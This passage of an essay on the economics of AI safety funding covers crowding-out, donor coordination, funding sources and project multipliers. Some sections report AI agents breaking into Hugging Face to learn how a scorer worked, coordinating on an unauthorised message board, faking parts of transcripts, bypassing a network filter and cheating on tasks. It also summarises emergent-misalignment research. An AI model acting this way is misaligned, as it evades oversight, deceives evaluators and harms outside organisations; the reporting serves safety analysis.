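People also go the other way, from donor-funded organisations to firms. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety now called Coefficient Giving. He led a team that investigated when advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be, and he wrote long public reports on AI systems that seek power or deceive their developers. In November 2025 he left for Anthropic to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave, and he explained his reasons in *Leaving Open Philanthropy,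 going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025).

Philanthropy had paid for the work that made Carlsmith useful to Anthropic. If a firm hires someone trained on a grant, the grant has saved the firm some of the cost of training, but that doesn't mean the donor's money was wasted. The net benefit of the move depends on who would otherwise have had each job. Suppose Carlsmith does 10 units of good a year at Anthropic, where the next-best candidate would have done 7, and would have done 8 at Open Philanthropy, where his successor does 6. The move then adds 3 units at Anthropic and loses 2 at Open Philanthropy, for a net gain of 1. A full estimate would also include what the other candidate does instead and what the successor would have done otherwise.

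Carlsmith was unsure about the move, mostly because he might do more valuable work elsewhere. He didn't explain how he weighed the alternatives, but he thought his background suited him unusually well to the job. He also took seriously the objection that the main danger comes from models that disobey their instructions, in which case writing better instructions doesn't help much. One reader thought Carlsmith would do more good by campaigning for an international treaty on AI.

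He also accepted that Anthropic may already employ too many of the people who care about AI safety. In the Glass.ai count, almost a third of the four firms' safety staff worked there. Colleagues concentrated at one firm may come to think alike and be reluctant to criticise their employer, and a comparison of two jobs leaves out these risks. Carlsmith negotiated the right to publish his own views on AI without approval, except when he writes about his work for Anthropic, but someone with less standing might not get such terms.

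Carlsmith makes a similar point about Anthropic as a whole. He thinks the world is better with the company than without it, but says that imagining its absence requires asking what its staff would do instead. Some would probably work at nonprofits and seek money from donors.

### A move out of a firm

Rishub Jain joined Google DeepMind's safety team in 2023. He worked on ways for people and AI systems to check AI behaviour together, and in 2024 he and his colleagues reported that the combination found more problems than AI did alone. According to NDTV Profit, the advantage was modest, which discouraged some of the researchers. Jain thought there was much more to explore. He left the team but continued the research in his spare time, paying for some of the computing power himself.

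Jain left the company in May 2026 and started a nonprofit called Sampura Research with Joshua Jacob, another former Google employee. They had raised $6.5 million, with a further $4.2 million pledged, to build better "judges", systems that decide whether an AI has behaved correctly. Jain had first asked Coefficient Giving for a small grant to cover research expenses, and its staff encouraged him to come back with something more ambitious.

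The grant displaced very little of Google DeepMind's safety work, at least in Jain's case, because he had already left the safety team. The company had also lost interest in the idea, so c is probably high. But Jain had considered a career as an independent researcher, and he would have kept working on the idea even without a large grant. The money therefore adds the difference between his work as an independent researcher and the work of a whole organisation.

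Most of the offset will therefore depend on whom Sampura hires. At $300,000 per researcher a year, $6.5 million would pay for about 14 people for 18 months. If half of them came from Google DeepMind's safety team, that team would lose about 7% to 13% of its staff, based on the earlier estimate of its size. It could replace them, but perhaps not quickly or with people who know Gemini as well.

Jain expects to have more resources for this research at a nonprofit than he had at Google. A rich firm can be a poor place to pursue an idea its managers think little of. But his former colleagues may be right to doubt the idea, and they knew the work better than most donors could. Their doubts are a reason to lower u rather than raise s.

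Some people leave firms for reasons unrelated to grants. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026 after objecting to the company's defence contracts. A nonprofit that hires someone who has already resigned does not draw that person away from the firm, and may keep them in the field.

### The thermostat argument

Even if a grant doesn't directly change firms' budgets or staff, it could reduce their effort by making people less worried. Some people in AI safety argue that the amount of safety work regulates itself, like the temperature in a room with a thermostat. When an AI system does something alarming in public, firms and governments become more aware of the risk and work harder to reduce it. This leads to fewer alarming incidents, so people worry less and the effort falls again. On this view, a donor who pays for work that prevents visible failures adds to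 the total, but firms and governments then do a little less themselves.

Outside funding can displace a firm's own effort even if it pays for research that no firm was planning to do, and even if that research works perfectly. The loss comes later, when a firm that has had few safety problems that year sees no reason to expand its safety team. This differs from the argument that a firm would have done the same research anyway.

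People whose main fear is that AI will eventually take control from humans extend this argument. While AI systems are too weak to do that, a serious failure is survivable and might frighten governments into a treaty. Once the systems are strong enough, inadequate safety would lead to a takeover rather than a warning. On this view, preventing today's failures could do some harm, because people would lose chances to learn from mistakes while they can still recover from them. People who hold this view would rather fund political campaigns, ways of verifying a treaty, or ambitious research that only pays off later. They might also keep some methods for controlling AI systems secret until the systems are dangerous enough to need them.

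They admit that the adjustment is slow and uneven, and that governments may do too little or too much. They also expect the harm to be small, because minor incidents might prompt firms to do the same preventive work even without the grant.

A donor can estimate the offset by multiplying the reduction in the chance of a major public failure by the extra safety spending the failure would cause. Suppose a failure would lead firms to spend an extra $100 million on safety, and a $1 million grant lowers the chance of one by 0.1 percentage points. The expected loss of safety spending is $100,000, a tenth of the grant, so s is 0.1. If the grant lowers the chance by a whole percentage point, the expected loss is $1 million and s is 1. If the $100 million figure is right, the grants that reduce the risk most per dollar are therefore also the most likely to be fully offset by lower spending from firms.

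### What firms did after the Hugging Face incident

The best test so far is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. An outside investigation by METR (August 2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that about 700 agents had taken part.

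OpenAI paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic found that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests. It says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it stopped external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

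These decisions were major sacrifices for companies in a race. They support the first half of the thermostat argument, because a visible failure did lead firms to take more precautions. But the break-in doesn't account for all of those precautions. On 7 August OpenAI had said it couldn't rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, would reach the company's highest level of hacking risk, which was a separate reason for stricter controls. Anthropic also had its own incidents to deal with.

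The responses are also easier to measure in weeks of delayed training than in safety research. Neither company has published how many safety researchers it hired or how much more it spent as a result. A pause gives existing staff time to fix a problem but adds no researchers. The $100 million in the example could therefore be far too high or too low.

The precautions didn't last long enough, or didn't cover the right things. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused the training of its most capable models again, according to the Press Trust of India in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). These events fit the thermostat idea, in which effort falls as alarm fades and rises after a new scare, but they also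 fit a company that fixed one hole and then discovered another.

The second half of the argument is that firms do less when nothing goes wrong. We can't tell from the incident whether this is true, because nobody can observe a July 2026 in which better monitoring stopped the agents on the first day. OpenAI might have relaxed, or its staff might have been just as frightened by a failure they caught in time. A firm's own safety team usually learns about near misses even when the public doesn't, so preventing public damage wouldn't necessarily remove all the pressure inside the firm. It would reduce outside pressure more. A US senator opened an investigation of OpenAI over the break-in, and there would have been no break-in to investigate if the agents had never reached Hugging Face.

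### Reasons to prevent failures anyway

Preventing a failure benefits the people it would have hurt, whatever politicians might have learned from it. If an incident would do $1 billion of damage, a $1 million grant that lowers its chance by one percentage point prevents $10 million of expected harm. Leaving a flaw in place so that its failure can serve as a warning gambles with other people's safety, without their consent and without knowing how bad the failure will be. That is true even if a donor who cares only about extinction may consider the harm too small to matter compared with the value of the warning.

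Alarmed firms may also not do the right work. A company embarrassed by its model's behaviour wants that behaviour to stop, and the quickest way may be to train the model until the behaviour no longer shows up in tests. The same fault could remain and be harder to detect. If a dollar spent in a panic does half as much good as a dollar spent on careful research, the donor should halve the offset, so the s of 0.1 in the example becomes 0.05.

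Fear is also more useful when someone has a solution ready. In the month after a break-in, a firm can install a monitoring method that already works but doesn't have time to invent one. Research that looked unnecessary before the incident may then have a much higher u. The people who make the thermostat argument apply the same reasoning to politics. They think the world would have been better prepared for Covid if well-funded groups had already had plans for governments to adopt.

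Much safety research has no effect on warning signs. Grant C, for example, might pay for a theory that no firm will use for ten years, so it won't prevent incidents soon. Grant B could increase alarm, since its investigators publish what they find. If their report leads a firm to do safety work worth a tenth of the grant's output, s for grant B is −0.1 instead of 0, and its estimated effect rises from 0.168 to about 0.185. Grant A is the most likely to reduce firms' own effort by reducing alarm, because a better check on models' written reasoning is meant to catch bad behaviour before anyone outside the firm sees it. But it would have to prevent many incidents before the lost alarm mattered as much as the 90 per cent chance that a firm will produce the same method six months later.

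## How do other donors change the value of a gift?

Just as a firm may be about to do the work a grant pays for, another donor may be planning to fund it. A few donors to AI safety are rich enough to fund all three grants easily. In the table, the new-money share, f, is 0.8 for grant A. It can be much lower if a large funder decides how much an organisation should have and then pays whatever is missing.

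Suppose the nonprofit behind grant A is $1 million short of its budget, and a large foundation has a 70 per cent chance of filling the gap. If the donor pays first, there is a 70 per cent chance that the gift only saves the foundation $1 million. The expected new money for the project is

(1 − 0.7) × $1 million = $0.3 million

so f is 0.3, and the effect of grant A falls from 0.08 of a unit to 0.03.

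The other $0.7 million isn't lost, because the foundation still has it. Let v be the effect of $1 million that reaches the project, and w the effect of $1 million spent on whatever the foundation funds instead. Then

effect of a $1 million gift = f × v + (1 − f) × w

For grant A, v is 0.1. If the foundation spends its savings on outside investigations like grant B, w is 0.24 and the gift adds about 0.2 of a unit, twice as much as if the foundation had never heard of the nonprofit. If it funds neglected theory like grant C, w is about 0.09 and the gift adds about the same. If it keeps the money and never finds a good use for it, the gift adds only 0.03. A low f should therefore mainly concern donors who think they choose better than the foundation, or who think it is slow to spend.

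A donor can avoid some of the guesswork by waiting until the foundation has decided. If the foundation has said no, f is close to 1. If it has filled the gap, another $1 million pays for the nonprofit's next plan, which may be less useful, or goes into the nonprofit's savings. If the nonprofit saves the money, the foundation may see the savings a year later and give less, so the gift would replace the foundation's money after all.

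Even a gift of $1,000 can affect how much a foundation gives. Suppose the foundation fills funding gaps to the nearest $50,000. The gift usually won't change the foundation's grant, but it has about a 2 per cent chance of reducing it by $50,000, so the expected reduction is still $1,000.

### Gifts that other donors don't replace

Some funders refuse to pay more than a fixed share of an organisation's budget. If a foundation would like to give more but won't go above half, each outside dollar lets it add one of its own. With a limit of k, expressed as a fraction of the budget,

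f = 1 / (1 − k)

so f is 2 when the limit is a half and about 1.7 when it is 40 per cent. The earlier formula still works. With an f of 2 the effect is 2v − w, because the foundation's extra dollar has to come from something else it would have funded.

An organisation may also need money from a particular kind of donor. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, says it refuses money from AI firms, though they give it free use of their models. In September 2026 a Substack writer nevertheless accused it of a conflict of interest in assessing Anthropic. He argued that Coefficient Giving supports METR and gets most of its grant money from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who invested early in Anthropic. Protos, in *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, reported the accusation without checking it. Moskovitz replied that his foundation holds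 all the shares and that he doesn't benefit personally.

Even an unfair accusation gives a firm an excuse to ignore an awkward finding. Money from someone with no AI shares could therefore raise u for an investigation like grant B, even if a large funder would have paid for it anyway. This works better for small organisations than for one like METR, which announced $71 million of new commitments in six months, so another $1 million would hardly change whom it depends on.

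Large funders also leave some work unfunded. Coefficient Giving tells potential donors that it sometimes finds outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, chooses not to fund. Coefficient Giving is making a sales pitch, but it is also saying that some good projects need another donor. The blog Astral Codex Ten reported in September 2026 that billionaires were covering most of the obvious AI safety causes, while some partisan groups and political candidates couldn't accept certain institutional money and needed small donors. In March, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* suggested that groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to stop the development of more powerful AI, were unlikely to get much of the money from sales of Anthropic's shares.

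A gift isn't necessarily effective just because no other donor would have funded the same work. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* describes a country with many billionaires and almost no money for independent AI safety work. Other donors are unlikely to fund that work if a gift isn't made, but Chinese rules on charities make it hard to fund an independent group at all, so each dollar may produce very little.

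If every large funder has turned a project down, the donor should ask the nonprofit what reasons the funders gave. Funders reject most proposals, for many reasons, including having too few staff to read them.

### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money mainly for the investor Jaan Tallinn, accounts for other donors unusually explicitly. Its evaluators, called recommenders, give each applicant a marginal value function, a curve showing how much another dollar is worth at each level of funding. An algorithm uses the curves to send each successive portion of money to the applicant where it is worth most, given what the applicant has already received. Tallinn and any other funders then decide how much weight to give each recommender.

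Suppose a recommender values a nonprofit's first dollar at 10, and that the value falls in a straight line to 4 at $1 million. If the fund's money runs out when the best remaining use of a dollar is worth 4, the nonprofit gets $1 million. If a donor has already given it $400,000, the algorithm starts from that point on the line and gives only $600,000. The nonprofit's total is $1 million either way, so f is zero.

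The fund would have paid for the nonprofit's most valuable work without the donor's gift, so her gift freed $400,000 for the fund's next-best applicants. Each dollar is worth about 4 there, compared with an average of 8.8 for the nonprofit's work, so she did less than half as much good as she might think.

This assumes that the recommenders know about the gift and have drawn their curves well. Zvi, who has been a recommender, says he couldn't seriously investigate every promising application even after working more than the required hours. In his first round, in 2021, he struggled to find good applications. By 2024 there were plenty, and in 2025 many needed more money than the fund could give. So, at least in 2025, a donor who waited for the fund's decisions could probably find good work that still needed money.

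Applicants can ask to receive part of their SFF money as a matching pledge, which the fund pays only if other people give too. In 2025 it offered to match gifts to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute up to $1.3 million, and gifts to Palisade Research, which demonstrates how AI systems can attack computers, up to $900,000. Organisations volunteer for matching because the algorithm then treats a dollar from the fund as worth more than a dollar to them, so a match is not a special endorsement.

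A match doesn't always double a gift. If other donors would have given enough to use up the whole pledge, the donor's $1,000 only claims matching money that someone else would have claimed. If the match is one for one and there is a chance p that others would use it all up,

f = 2 − p

If p is 0.8, a $1,000 gift brings the organisation an expected $1,200. The donor should also subtract the value of what the fund would otherwise have done with the other $200.

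### Money promised and money paid

Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and the effective altruism community since 2014, according to América TeVé's *El debut bursátil récord de Anthropic impulsa una ola filantrópica*. Only part of that went to AI safety, but some of its recent grants in the field are large, such as $36 million to Redwood Research. In September 2026 it also invited people to start new organisations through Project Tailwind. According to the terms quoted by Astral Codex Ten, founders can get up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, or more if the team has a strong record. At $300,000 a researcher, $20 million would employ about 67 people for a year, more than a tenth of McAleese's 2025 count of the whole technical AI safety field.

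One smaller source, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. Most grants are between $100,000 and $2 million.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could become a much bigger donor. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that the foundation would begin by committing $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", but didn't say how the money would be split. The foundation's home page now lists three priority programmes, without budgets: curing diseases, helping communities and charities use AI, and AI Resilience. Only AI Resilience covers safety, and it is also meant to increase AI's benefits. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, joined the foundation's board in September 2026. That makes grants for alignment more likely, but there is no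 published amount to use in an estimate.

Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 valued the company at $1.5 trillion, as KSL reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Anthropic plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity. The company also adds shares of its own when its 5,300 employees give theirs to charity. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

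| Source | Amount | Stage | Share for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's grants since 2014 | Over $8 billion | Already directed | One of several causes |
| Project Tailwind | Up to $20 million per seed grant | Open to applicants | All |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | Commitment | Part of one programme |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | About $75 billion at the listing price | Planned | Not announced |
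| Anthropic's co-founders | $112 billion at the listing price | Pledged | Not announced |
| Anthropic's staff | Unknown | Mostly unavailable until spring 2027 | Each person decides |

Only the first row shows money that a funder has already given out. The value of the founders' pledge changes with the share price. Transformer estimated it at $37.8 billion in March 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion. The pledge's value has since tripled, although no one has promised a larger share of their wealth. Critics also say the pledges aren't legally binding.

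Nonprofits have relied on promises from a rich young company before. Sam Bankman-Fried's charitable fund promised grants to many AI safety and effective altruism groups, which suffered when his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022. Some had to return money. Anthropic has a real product and revenue, so its staff's past gifts should be safe even if its shares crash. But nonprofits can't pay next month's salaries with donations that depend on shares staff may sell next year.

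Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, projects that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. That figure covers all charity, and much of the money will go to causes other than AI safety. According to the US Treasury secretary, at least one Anthropic co-founder will soon give to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children.

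### Giving now or later

If a lot more money is coming, a donor might do more good by giving before it arrives. Jeff Kaufman, who leads a group that looks for early signs of new pandemics, made this case in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (jefftk, 2025). In his example, he has $200,000 to give to a charity that will receive $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year. He could give it all now or half in each year. Giving the second $100,000 now would increase this year's funding by 9 per cent, while giving it next year would increase that year's funding by only 1 per cent.

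How much this matters depends on how fast returns fall. If returns are logarithmic, the $100,000 does nearly nine times as much good this year as next. If progress follows the square root of spending, the money does about three times as much. Berger expects a change of similar size in global health. The Slovene newspaper Delo reports in *Tehnološka podjetja napovedujejo največji val vlaganj v dobrodelnost* that he thinks new money could raise the cost of saving one more child's life from about $5,000 to $15,000 or more.

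Kaufman thinks early money is especially valuable if it prepares an organisation to use later money, because growing takes time. He and his wife had given half their income since 2014, but he writes in *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* that they acted on this argument in 2025 by drawing on their savings to give 81 per cent. He acknowledged that he could be wrong if Anthropic failed, its listing took years, or its staff preferred other causes. The listing came seven months before the date forecasters had thought most likely, around June 2027, but nobody yet knows what the staff will fund.

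But large funders can read the same forecasts. If they expect money to be plentiful next year, they should spend more of their own this year, until a dollar does as much good in either year. In Kaufman's example, spending $4 million this year instead of next would change the two years' totals from $1 million and $10 million to $5 million and $6 million. A dollar given this year would then do only 1.2 times as much good as a dollar given next year. Project Tailwind's large seed grants seem to be a move toward earlier spending, but existing funders can't spend shares that Anthropic's staff still own.

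The money may also never arrive. Stan warns that independent scrutiny of AI firms increasingly depends on those firms' share prices, so a crash could leave investigators short of money. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted reported that Claude's answer was 10 per cent, though that person would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have much of their wealth in AI. If so, adding them as donors does little to spread the risk.

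A crash is a reason to keep some money back, but perhaps not much. Suppose that in Kaufman's example there is a 90 per cent chance that others give $10 million next year, and a 10 per cent chance that a crash cuts this to $2 million. With logarithmic returns, a dollar given next year does this much good, compared with 1 for a dollar given now:

0.9 × (1/10) + 0.1 × (1/2) = 0.14

It would be 0.10 with no risk of a crash. Giving now still does about seven times as much good. Another of Chen's commenters suggested that a reserve would also be less useful if a crash slowed AI down and left more time to make it safe.

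### Whether the field can use the money

The case for giving early is weaker if AI safety is already short of people to do the work or choose the grants. KSL quotes Kumar Garg, whose organisation matches funders with scientific projects, as saying that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". If the co-founders gave 1 per cent of their $112 billion to technical AI safety, the money could pay all 600 people in McAleese's count $300,000 a year for about six years. Unless many more people joined the field, much of that money would only raise their pay.

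In *The Flood*, an essay on AI politics, Leicht sees the same problem in Washington, where only a handful of AI safety groups are ready to use large political donations. New donors who pour money into those few groups could provoke a backlash and scare politicians away from the subject, but money they hold back does nothing. He wants donors to build a wider range of groups first. Technical research carries less risk of a political backlash, but a small team whose budget suddenly triples can still hire badly.

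Capacity can grow quickly when people move in from other fields. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which hopes to employ 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and up to 100 by September 2027. If it reaches 100, its staff will equal a sixth of McAleese's count.

Kaufman and the people who worry about capacity can agree that if people will be scarce in 2027, money that trains them in 2026 is valuable. They disagree about whether people are already scarce. Zvi's experience suggests that money was scarcer than people in 2025. By September 2026, most of the obvious causes had funding, so money was probably less scarce. A donor who gives early should ask what the organisation can do with the money this year. If the organisation would only save it, the gift adds to next year's much larger budget.

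Early money may be better spent on more evaluators. Suppose an evaluator costs $300,000 a year and helps a fund allocate $50 million. If her advice makes those grants 5 per cent more effective, it is worth $2.5 million of extra giving. The 5 per cent is a guess, but it is plausible because SFF's recommenders are short of time.

### What f to use

Nobody seems to have measured how AI safety funders react to one another's gifts, so f has to be judged project by project. For grant A, 0.8 now looks too high unless the nonprofit has asked Coefficient Giving for funding and been turned down. If its plan could win a Project Tailwind grant, 0.3 is more realistic. For a project outside a large funder's scope, 0.9 or more is reasonable. An organisation can usually tell a donor which of these applies, though it has an incentive to suggest that its funding gap will last.

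Small donors can improve f by waiting for the large funders' decisions or by supporting groups that can't take institutional money. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441* describes grantmaking.ai, a public list of AI safety projects that want funding, where donors can share evaluations and coordinate their gifts. Someone with $20,000 and no time to do any of this could give to a fund whose choices she trusts. She loses little by doing so if the fund would otherwise have filled her favourite project's funding gap.

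If a donor with $50 million a year doesn't fund a project, there may be no larger funder to fill the gap, but if it does, smaller donors may withdraw. If $1 million from the large donor leads smaller ones to withdraw $300,000, f is 0.7 and the nonprofit depends on one donor. The large donor can reduce that risk by paying no more than half of any budget, but the nonprofit may then spend research time raising the other half. It is better for the large donor to announce early which projects it will fund and up to what amount, so that a donor with $20,000 can give it elsewhere.

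## When can a small organisation have a large effect?

A small organisation can have a large effect if its work changes what firms get for their much larger budgets. Suppose a nonprofit spends $2 million developing a better way to find faults in models. If this makes $500 million of firms' safety spending 2 per cent more productive for a year, the firms get what another $10 million would have bought. A project's multiplier is the value of its effects on other people's budgets divided by its own cost, which here is five. In general,

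multiplier = B × g × Y / K

where B is the yearly spending that the project affects, g is the rise in productivity, Y is the number of years the rise lasts, and K is the project's cost. The project breaks even if its chance of success is 1 divided by the multiplier, or 20 per cent. A donor could pay for four failures for every success and lose nothing.

It's easy to overestimate how much research spending a new method will make more productive. Safety staff at four firms cost about $220 million a year, according to the Glass.ai count, but few projects would help all of those staff. If a method only helps people who study models' written reasoning, and they cost $25 million a year, it has to make them 40 per cent more productive to be worth $10 million a year.

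The donor also has to allow for what the firms would have done themselves. If c is 0.25, as for grant A, the $10 million shrinks to $2.5 million and the project needs an 80 per cent chance of success. If the gain lasts only a year because the firms would have found the method by then, Y already includes this and the donor shouldn't deduct it again. A firm that gets 2 per cent more from its safety team could also cut the team by 2 per cent, in which case safety would not improve.

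But the $10 million estimate may be too low. If researchers duplicate each other's work so much that λ is 0.5, getting 2 per cent more results by spending alone would take about 4 per cent more money, or $20 million.

### A finding that firms take up

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues, most of whom worked outside the large firms, fine-tuned language models (trained them further on a small set of examples) to write insecure code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper by another team, the models also began giving toxic answers to general questions, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in a downloadable Chinese model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It didn't appear when the researchers used secure code, or insecure code presented as teaching material, so the security holes alone didn't cause it.

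OpenAI followed this up within months. In *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), its researchers trained GPT-4o on wrong answers about one narrow subject at a time, then had a second model judge GPT-4o's replies to open-ended questions. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Reinforcement learning produced the same effect in o3-mini, a reasoning model, most strongly in a version that OpenAI hadn't trained to refuse harmful requests.

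The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to look inside GPT-4o and found a feature that became much more active after training on wrong answers. In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. Training on 120 examples of secure code was enough to bring a model misaligned by insecure code down to zero on the researchers' measure of misalignment.

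OpenAI owned GPT-4o and had the tools to discover the effect, but *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of OpenAI's study, credits Betley and colleagues with the discovery. That is fairly good evidence that OpenAI was not close to publishing it. It is weaker evidence that the effect would have gone unnoticed for long, since firms and their customers often train models on narrow sets of examples and someone might have seen it. If other people would have found it at a rate of 0.5 a year, c over three years is about 0.52, which is still twice the value for grant A.

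The benefit of the finding is harder to estimate. The paper by Wang and colleagues has 11 authors. If each spent four months on it, at the assumed $600,000 per person a year, OpenAI put $2.2 million of staff time into the follow-up. Those people would otherwise have studied something else, so the gain is only the extra value of this work over their next-best project. If it was 20 per cent more useful, the gain is $440,000, which is less than the $600,000 cost of two independent researchers working for a year at $300,000 each.

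So for the multiplier to exceed one, the finding must also have helped other teams or made some model safer. It clearly helped other teams, since OpenAI links to several that took it up. OpenAI's own follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, reports that other features become less active in misaligned models and that reactivating some of them can reverse the misalignment. OpenAI also suggested in 2025 that the method could make models safer by becoming an early warning system during training. If such a system stops one badly misaligned model from reaching the public, the original experiment will have been well worth its cost. But this was only a proposal, and changing how a company trains its products is much harder than publishing a follow-up.

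### An outside investigation of OpenAI

Outsiders can also contribute by being independent. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely when nobody can be sure they are trustworthy. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board the agents had set up without permission.

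OpenAI had disclosed the message board at a security conference on 5 August. But people generally thought that one or two agents were responsible until the investigators counted about 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

METR's report also corrected the usual account of the motive. The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how a hacking test's automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would read their transcripts and reject answers they had got by cheating. Journalists had described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers, but the investigators found that the agents had worked out how to produce those within hours of finding each other. As far as the investigators could tell, the scorer did neither of the things the agents feared, and they could have got full marks by handing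 in what they had.

A firm might do better to remove the impossible tasks that led its agents to cheat. If it thought the agents wanted the answers, it might only lock the answers away, which would leave their actual motive unchanged. The investigators also found that agents had faked small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, which matters to any firm that relies on transcripts to catch misbehaviour.

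OpenAI published its own report on the same day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes it as a full account in which OpenAI admits its monitoring was inadequate but leaves out the prompt its researchers gave the agents. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary, faults OpenAI's report for including almost none of the models' reasoning in their own words, which METR did publish.

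Some of METR's findings would probably have come out anyway. An investigator writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that they started a week before OpenAI's conference talk, so OpenAI was reaching some of the same conclusions at the same time. The company could have counted the agents from its own records. It seems less likely that OpenAI alone would have published a detailed account of why the agents did it, so the 0.8 used as c for grant B is reasonable for that part. OpenAI also acknowledges in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the outside assessment informed its own analysis.

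METR kept to its rule against taking money from AI firms, but its free use of OpenAI's models for the investigation was worth about $400,000. The three investigators' time was worth about $140,000, assuming they worked full time for the four weeks between their first visit and publication and cost as much as a firm's researchers. OpenAI therefore supplied most of the resources.

A donor couldn't have bought the investigation for $140,000 in July, because the investigators and their reputation had to exist already. METR lists 25 technical staff. It has to compete with the large firms for them, as its founder explains in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, so they might cost $15 million a year. METR's first large institutional funding came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) says METR planned to use the money to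 test whether AI systems could act as autonomous agents. Other supporters include foundations, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute. METR can't accept donations from employees of the leading AI companies. Donors had paid to build both METR and Redwood before there was an incident to investigate, and a donor should compare that kind of spending with the benefits.

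### A measure that everyone can use

METR is better known for its time horizon, a measure of how long a task an AI system can complete. METR finds out how long skilled people take to do a range of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50 per cent. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of two hours completes two thirds of one-hour tasks and one third of four-hour tasks.

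Most AI tests produce a percentage, which stops being informative as models approach 100 and can't be compared with the percentage on the next test. Measuring tasks by how long they take people allows models to be compared over many years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives task lengths of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR later corrected its figures, lowering those for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

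Governments and firms both use the measure. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that a stricter version, which requires success on 80 per cent of tasks, was doubling every 4.2 months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives a doubling time of roughly four months and extrapolates that in 2027 AI systems could do work that takes people weeks.

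A firm could easily have built something similar, since it mainly takes money to pay skilled people to do the tasks. But its rivals would have had an obvious reason to distrust the result, and if each firm had used its own measure, nobody could have compared their results. Part of METR's contribution was being first and independent. Without METR, another group might have set the standard a year or two later, so c is probably high but not close to 1.

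A better forecast is useful only if someone acts on it. If the time horizon led firms to start $500 million of safety work a month earlier, the benefit could be many times METR's budget, but it is small if people only used the measure to improve their presentations. There is more evidence that firms acted on an earlier METR project, which prototyped a way for developers to strengthen their safeguards as tests showed their models becoming more capable. METR says many developers have since adopted policies based on that idea. Such policies commit firms to some action, though they can be weak, and METR is describing its own influence.

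A shared measure also needs upkeep. By May 2026 METR considered figures above 16 hours unreliable, because its tasks were too short for the best models. It had helped Epoch AI, a research group, create longer tasks in which agents rebuild complex programs without seeing the original code. Agents were already finishing some that would take people weeks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that agents had cheated in some of the long runs that seemed successful, so somebody has to check those too. A donor who pays once for a measure like this may find it out of date in two years.

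### Work that firms would rather not do

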